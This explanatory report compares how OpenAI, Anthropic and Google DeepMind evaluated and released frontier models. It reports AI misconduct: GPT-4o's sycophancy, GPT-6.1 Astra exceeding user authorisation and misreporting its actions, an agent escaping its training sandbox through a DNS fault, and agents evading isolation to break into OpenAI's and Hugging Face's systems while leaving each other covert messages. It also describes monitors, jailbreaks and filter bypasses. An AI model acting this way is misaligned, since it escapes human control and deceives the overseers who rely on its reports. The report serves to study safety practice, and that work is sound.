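A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If those ratings reward flattery, a model trained on them will do well in a test that counts them, and adding a million users would only measure the same preference more precisely. The failure had little to do with the rule of three, because sycophancy was common enough for a modest test to find. OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for it. The testers' unease was the only evidence independent of this feedback, and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

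OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night, staff reduced the worst effects by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed two days of use by a very large number of people to recognise a common behaviour, and withdrawing a model would not help much if someone had already released a pathogen.

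OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight and improve its offline and A/B tests. It would let volunteers try some models before release, announce even subtle updates and list the known limitations of each update.

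### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over a kind of behaviour it had previously only tracked. The company was releasing models quickly at the time. GPT-6 Astra launched in early September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. At that level, the 2025 framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, while evidence about Astra was still coming in, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It set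 stronger safeguards for Astra and launched it within weeks.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

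A user might ask an agent to repair a program and give it permission to edit one folder. The agent exceeds its authority if it changes a file elsewhere to make the repair easier, and it misreports its actions if it then says every test passed when it had skipped one. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks. This may be part of the explanation, since an agent that keeps trying when blocked has more opportunities to find a way around a restriction.

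Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to the company, without naming the person who made it. Under the framework's ordinary procedure, OpenAI's leadership would have made the final decision. By November, OpenAI was saying it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By then it had also published risk ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, including a rating of Critical for cybersecurity.

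### The incidents behind the decision

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during a pause in training. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a way out of its training environment, which should have had no internet access. It exploited a fault in the domain name system, which matches names on a network to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours.

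In August, OpenAI had set a standard that staff were expected to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was one of these, the response took about five times as long as the standard allowed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It also added barriers in two independent layers.

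Around the same time, the company disclosed other cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. The most serious incident happened in July, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had also used an internal software store to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to have no contact. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

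Outside experts welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the matter at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release after poor safety results. But he said such choices should not depend on a voluntary process, and he asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided.

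Barez also pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but didn't say what score would have met it. Without a definition and a passing score, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next model under more commercial pressure. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, and has asked governments to strengthen public institutions' ability to evaluate models before deployment.

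### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it had changed its safeguards since the Hugging Face incident. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage. The company gives different weight at each stage to four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

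OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains models without a live internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

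The risk changes when employees start to use a model for real work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors could catch a problem. Cheating, for example, is easier to catch when the model writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

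Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models. Internal use shows what a model does over long tasks with real access, which is evidence the GPT-4o review lacked. But employees are few compared with the public, and most are not trying to cause harm. A failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks would probably not appear during internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases.

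### When common misbehaviour warns of a catastrophe

Neither decision rested on direct evidence of a catastrophic risk. In the GPT-4o case, the harm was widespread and the review had no test for it. The two failures reported for GPT-6.1 Astra were also common enough to measure, but they matter partly because the same tendencies could lead to more serious harm. For example, an agent that ignores the limits on a folder might also ignore those on a power company's control system.

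Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and 1 in 100,000 of those cases causes a disaster. The disaster rate is then 1 in 100 million tasks. Testers who run 100,000 tasks should see about 100 cases of overreach and almost certainly no disaster. If the next version produces about 200 cases in the same number of tasks, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the same share of cases still causes disasters, the risk of disaster has doubled too, and the testers have learned this without seeing one.

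This inference is sound only if the common and rare behaviour have the same cause. Overreach in small tasks could well have the same cause as a serious attack by an agent on systems it was not meant to touch. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since models that got around controls in a test went on to break into another company, although the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But a test of scope and honesty reveals almost nothing about the risk that a model will help a customer make a pathogen, because that model would be doing what the customer asked and might report its work accurately.

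The share of overreach cases that end in disaster must also stay roughly constant, but training can change it. Suppose developers train the agent on the cases they found, and overreach falls tenfold to 1 in 10,000 tasks, but only the trivial cases disappear. The disaster rate is still 1 in 100 million. Barez similarly warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place.

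Tests of a single agent can also mislead reviewers about how a group of agents will behave. Baronchelli cited research in which a group's size changed its behaviour in ways these tests could not always predict. This matters for OpenAI's models because the company has used as many as 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem.

A bad result on a common behaviour is therefore a better reason to withhold a model than a good result is to release one. OpenAI used the evidence in this more reliable way when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Inaccurate reporting by a model strengthens the case for caution, because people who supervise agents often depend on the agents' reports. If a model exceeds its authority more often and also hides it more often, the number of known incidents could fall while the real number rises.

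Counts of real incidents need similar care. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 cases in which agents had escaped their testing environments. Eighty escapes in 10,000 test runs would be a rate a thousand times higher than 80 in ten million, and we can't tell from the count alone which is closer to the actual rate.

### How long testing lasts

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, but some testers of the newer o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

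The second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated a few days later, contains a longer defence. OpenAI wrote that it could now produce better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Slower, deeper studies would periodically check that the automated tests still worked.

Whether this is a good answer depends on the test. If 1,000 copies of a model each hold five-minute conversations one at a time, they can finish 100,000 conversations in a little over eight hours. If each trial is a day-long programming task, the same copies need 100 days to finish 100,000 trials. Automation also can't do much to shorten a study in which novices attempt laboratory work, and it can't give experts the weeks they may need to discover a new attack.

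The published dates suggest that Astra's assessment took longer than the one described for o3, at least for hacking. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating about three and a half weeks after it first found that it couldn't rule that level out. This timing is for one ability in one model, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face incident.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which left little time for new long studies unless work on the two models overlapped. Reviewers could still find the two regressions because they were comparing common behaviours in the new model and its predecessor, which requires many short trials that OpenAI can run in parallel. A laboratory study of novices would take as long for GPT-6.1 Astra as for any earlier model, because the cells would take as long to grow.

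## Claude Opus 4 and the decision to add safeguards without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It added stronger safeguards anyway, because its rules treated a model as dangerous until the company could show otherwise. For the first eleven months, however, the filters at the centre of those safeguards did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors.

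### Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of the company's earlier models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and securing it against most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 requires protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would keep criminal and terrorist groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, but it had not yet specified that level's requirements.

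A model needs ASL-3 safeguards once it reaches the policy's threshold for helping novices with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic compares what novices could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

Anthropic must carry out a full assessment when "effective compute" has grown fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or when six months of fine-tuning and better ways of using a model have accumulated. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order an assessment at any time. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and at that pace a fourfold gain takes a little under five months. The time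 limit used to be three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

| Step | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Is the model notably more capable than the last one fully assessed? | If not, testing ends |
| Comprehensive assessment | Is the model unlikely to reach a threshold, even with foreseeable improvements? | A Capability Report |
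| Capability decision | Has the company shown that the model is far enough below the threshold? | If so, ASL-2; if not, ASL-3 |
| Safeguards assessment | Do the protections meet the ASL-3 standard? | A Safeguards Report |
| Follow-up capability assessment, in parallel | Is the model far enough below the next threshold? | If so, ASL-3 is sufficient |
| Safeguards decision | Has the company shown that the protections are adequate? | Deploy the model or restrict it |

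The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make both decisions. Before going ahead, they share each decision and the report it is based on with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Neither body has to approve the release under this procedure.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests on Opus 4 and wrote the Capability Report, which a separate internal team critiqued. The testers examined versions of the model from several points in training, including some without safety training. They reported the highest score that any version achieved, in case the final version scored low by chance.

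The same two officials can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement of Opus 4's safeguards to eight days later. The new version expanded the list of malicious insiders that the ASL-3 security standard does not have to protect against. Anthropic argued that the threats at this level did not warrant protection against these insiders, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the first model had to meet it.

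### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic uses two kinds of tests. A poor score on a rule-out test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A rule-in test sets a higher bar and often involves human volunteers, and a strong score is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Most tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, so it applied ASL-3. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra's hacking ability fifteen months later.

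After releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need for them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start learning from their faults. Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the basic protections were enough.

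An example shows why a company might act before it has proof. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost $50 million a year in computing, staff time and blocked legitimate work. If the model is above the threshold and has only basic safeguards, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and the stronger safeguards would prevent 80% of it.

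| Expected cost per year | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Stronger safeguards | $50 million | $250 million |

The stronger safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 50/800, or about 6%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave them off whenever the chance was between 6% and 95%, even though they would be worth adding.

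The result depends heavily on the chance of an attack. If that were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would prevent at most $8 million of expected loss and would never justify their cost. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the company could not quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. The rule lets reviewers act without an estimate, but anyone who adopts it assumes that the chance of an attack is not negligible.

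Unneeded safeguards cause problems that a company can correct later, unlike the release of a pathogen. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so Anthropic exempts some vetted users from them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company later retrained another model's filters to block far fewer harmless requests.

The rule was also easier to follow because the safeguards already existed. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out the need for ASL-4, it would have had to meet a standard it had not yet written. As models improve, the rule becomes less useful for distinguishing between them. Once no new model can pass the rule-out tests, every new model gets the stronger safeguards, and the difficult decisions are about the next threshold.

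### Tests of planning and knowledge

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the central test, a trial of how much Claude helped people plan a biological attack. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

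The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic calculated this as a 2.53-fold improvement. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42%, a 1.70-fold improvement. Every participant still made critical errors.

Anthropic had judged that an improvement of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a fivefold improvement would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Based on the extremes of the ranges around the two averages, the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold improvement, because even perfect plans would have scored only four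 times the control group's 25%.

Other evidence raised concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any other model they had tried.

In two automated tests, the models had to carry out long virology tasks, including designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as requiring more evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

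Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle range on both tasks, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The company relied on the rest of the evidence, including the smaller improvement in the planning trial and Deloitte's view that the model did not significantly increase the potential for harm. The decision may well have been correct, although the planning trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. "Ruling out" a threshold was a judgment about all the evidence, and careful reviewers could have disagreed about where Sonnet 4 belonged.

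### The laboratory trial

Anthropic acknowledged that planning trials are weak substitutes for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

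Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. When growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that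 AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

In the transcripts, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which may explain why the benefit was limited. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Even so, people with AI tended to get further through the steps, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference.

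The planning trial suggested a large benefit, while the laboratory trial suggested a small and uncertain one. These results are compatible because a model can fill gaps in a written plan within two days without teaching someone to keep cells alive. Neither trial matched the policy's definition of the threshold, which gives an attacker up to a year.

Both trials may reveal little about the risk of a rare attack, because they measure the average effect on ordinary volunteers, while the danger may come from a few unusually able and determined people. If AI would make the decisive difference for one novice in 1,000, a group of 77 would have about a 93% chance of including no such person. The trials also cover only the technical work, which is one of several steps in an attack.

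The laboratory results came too late for the Opus 4 decision, but they show why the choice of rule matters. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have cited the lack of a difference in completion rates and left the safeguards off. Under Anthropic's rule, the same trial probably would not have been enough to show that a model was below the threshold, because it could not rule out a substantial benefit.

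### Approving the filters

After Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It assumed that a novice would need sustained help from the model, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get that help, an attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a subject. Anthropic aimed to make such jailbreaks hard to find and to fix them quickly.

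Claude Opus 4's main defence was a set of separate language models that scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones. At first, these filters covered only biological weapons. Other systems checked for jailbreaks afterwards, and Anthropic paid outsiders who reported them.

In a public challenge against earlier filters for chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The filters for Opus 4 later blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test items that Anthropic made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. This is weaker evidence than 10,000 independent items would provide, because results for items based on the same question may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, the survey correction that Kaur uses would reduce the 10,000 items to the equivalent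 of about 240 independent ones.

Anthropic also ran a planning trial with 24 novices in three groups of eight. One group used the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the internet group, but the jailbreak group did not, despite having an extra day. The jailbreak apparently got answers out of the model but made them less useful. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks.

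Anthropic did not expect its safeguards to work perfectly. It thought an effective public jailbreak might be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It wrote that a filter failure that let the model answer dangerous questions would be worse than a jailbreak, but it expected such failures to be rare.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, partly to improve later models. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on any of this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

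The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. The systems meant to catch the filters' mistakes therefore had nothing to examine, and nobody could find the missed exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that could stop even attackers with limited resources. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

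To look for misuse, the company had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to obtain harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 from the contractor exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although the information in a few conversations had both peaceful and harmful uses.

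The 30 clean transcripts are fairly reassuring. By the rule of three, they suggest that at most about 10% of the 378, or roughly 38 transcripts, involved misuse. The larger uncertainty is whether Sonnet 5 failed to flag dangerous conversations, since staff could not read 133 million exchanges to check. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and the company was mainly concerned about sustained help.

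Anthropic was less confident in its safeguards overall, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar undiscovered problems existed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the filters were still off, did not cover the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

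In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's main concern was also the possibility of similar mistakes. If someone claimed to have beaten the filters, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had bypassed the filters rather than found a jailbreak. A second failure came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw to get direct access to its models. For about two weeks, that access included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without the biological filters.

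### What the approval did not check

Anthropic had tested whether its filters could recognise dangerous requests but had not made sure that every request reached them. In the earlier example, a filter that stops 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests lets ten through. If 5% of the requests bypass the filter, about 60 get through, and a better filter could stop only about ten of those. The real number could be higher, because attackers who discover an unfiltered route will prefer it.

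Separate layers of protection also provide less safety when they can fail together. If a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests and later monitoring misses 1 in 10 of those, 1 in 1,000 gets past both. This assumes the two fail independently, but a single flag had disabled both.

Anthropic had planned to keep checking after the approval. It promised to list the places where its models ran, test whether the safeguards worked consistently across its products, and act within 30 days if it learned of a change that weakened its case. These checks depended on someone recognising that the contractor platforms needed protection. Anthropic also planned a yearly outside review of the policy, but that review covered whether the company had followed its procedures and would not necessarily have tested the filters.

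The triggers for a new assessment would not have helped either, because they respond to a more capable model or the passage of time, and the fault was in how Anthropic routed requests. The policy also required the company to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but the first renewal was not due until May 2026, a month after the gap ended. Anthropic could have used a much simpler check, sending a harmless test message through every route each day to see whether the filters blocked it. If the list of routes had included the contractor platforms, this check could have found the problem on the first day.

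## Gemini 2.5 and the question of what counts as a release

Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment when a model had become much more capable or enough time had passed. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, now also ties its fullest assessment to a model's first release outside the company. A lot then depends on what counts as a release and as a new model. Google gave the public an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the results of its tests for catastrophic abilities about a month later.

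### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, appears to be current.

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and accelerating or automating AI research. For example, a model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't put a number on severe harm. It also doesn't say how much expected harm it would accept, so its reviewers have to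 judge both.

Google looks for these abilities with early-warning tests and sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. Suppose the critical level for hacking corresponds to a score of 70 on some test, and models have been gaining less than 10 points between rounds of full testing. If the alert threshold is 60 and a model scores 59, its successors should not reach 70 before the next round. This safety margin works only if abilities improve fairly smoothly, an assumption that the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls "approximate continuity". At that time, Google tested at regular intervals and whenever a model's abilities had jumped exceptionally. A release between rounds could rely on the earlier results.

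When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it also means the company can clear an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

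For Gemini 2.5, an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test data and made the release decisions. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework no longer names a council and leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which must also review a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall but its new governance section as thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

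### What changed by version 3.1

Google now carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It checks later versions more quickly when it finishes a round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter forms of the early-warning tests. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

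The rule is narrower still because versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, however much Google has refined them since. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk.

Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models good enough at understanding their situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google also raised the recommended security for several critical levels to strengthen protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

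### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), dates the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March. VentureBeat reported that people could use it that day in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, or with a paid Gemini Advanced subscription. Within days, Google opened it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

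| Date in 2025 | What Google released or published |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, without a model card |
| 16 April | First model card, with no results from the framework's tests |
| 28 April | Updated card with detailed results |
| 6 May | A new version of the model, followed by a new card on 9 May |
| Late June | Longer technical report |
| 1 August | Card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

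It is harder to establish which tests Google had finished by 25 March. In early April, a spokesperson said that development and assurance evaluations had taken place before release. Assurance evaluations check whether a model follows Google's content policies, such as those on child safety, and are separate from the early-warning tests. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed the framework's tests among the checks held "prior to release", but Google was by then calling the model a preview, so the phrase could refer to either the March or April release.

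Google still had a reason to go ahead. It wrote that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Later results supported this, but they also showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer had a safety margin for hacking, because it had crossed the alert threshold for a critical level at which a model would cut the cost of a major cyberattack at least tenfold. The model solved only 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's new benchmark, but Google thought that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. The company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

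For the 6 May version, Google repeated some of the hacking tests and found about the same performance. It relied on the March results for the other areas.

Deep Think was a bigger change. Google's May product announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, described it as an experimental reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro that works on several hypotheses at once before answering. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the company ran a full set of tests because Deep Think differed exceptionally from the versions of 2.5 Pro it had already tested. Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through attack scenarios. They estimated that Deep Think helped substantially more than web searches with some steps. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for weapons and still met the one for hacking.

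Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, so it added safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before launch, although the independent testers had delivered only interim results.

In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold for weapons, and Google expected models developed before its next regular tests to stay below the critical level. By August, it could no longer be sure that Deep Think was below that level. The margin may therefore have been too small for a change of this size. Google noticed because it treated Deep Think as an exceptional jump. If it had classed Deep Think as another mode of a model it had already tested, it could have relied on the spring results and missed the warning.

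### The lawmakers' complaint and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published while the first model card was still missing, pointed out that Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google made these promises voluntarily, before laws such as California's required developers to publish safety information at release.

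PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* focuses on two of the Seoul promises. One was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider external evaluations where appropriate. PauseAI argued that Google broke the spirit of this promise by publishing its first model card weeks late and not mentioning outside tests. This is the weaker charge, because a company can publish an assessment late even if it finished the work on time.

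The complaint is stronger for the other promise, which was to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in risk assessment. Reporters asked Google in April whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the March release. Nothing the institute found could have influenced the decision to make the model public.

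Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the institute and other outside testers rigorously check its models. It had earlier said the card was missing because the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said in April that such releases were meant to let people try a model in a limited way, so that Google could collect feedback and improve the model before full production. She said Google had already run safety tests on the model and would publish the card when it reached full production.

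This argument has some merit, because a company can learn from a small release and a report on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But it doesn't fit a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, to publish safety reports on a set schedule, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

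### When a label postpones the review

Suppose a company gives an experimental model to 1,000 testers who each hold 20 conversations a day. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would appear about once every 14 years. The company then opens the same model, still labeled "experimental", to 200 million people who average five conversations a day. The failure now occurs about ten times a day. The model has not changed, so a rule that triggers reviews only for new abilities would not trigger one here.

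Google's framework allows reviewers to treat a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, and this example shows why that makes sense. The judgment holds only while the deployment stays small, so a company that relies on it needs to review the model again before widening access, whatever it calls the new stage.

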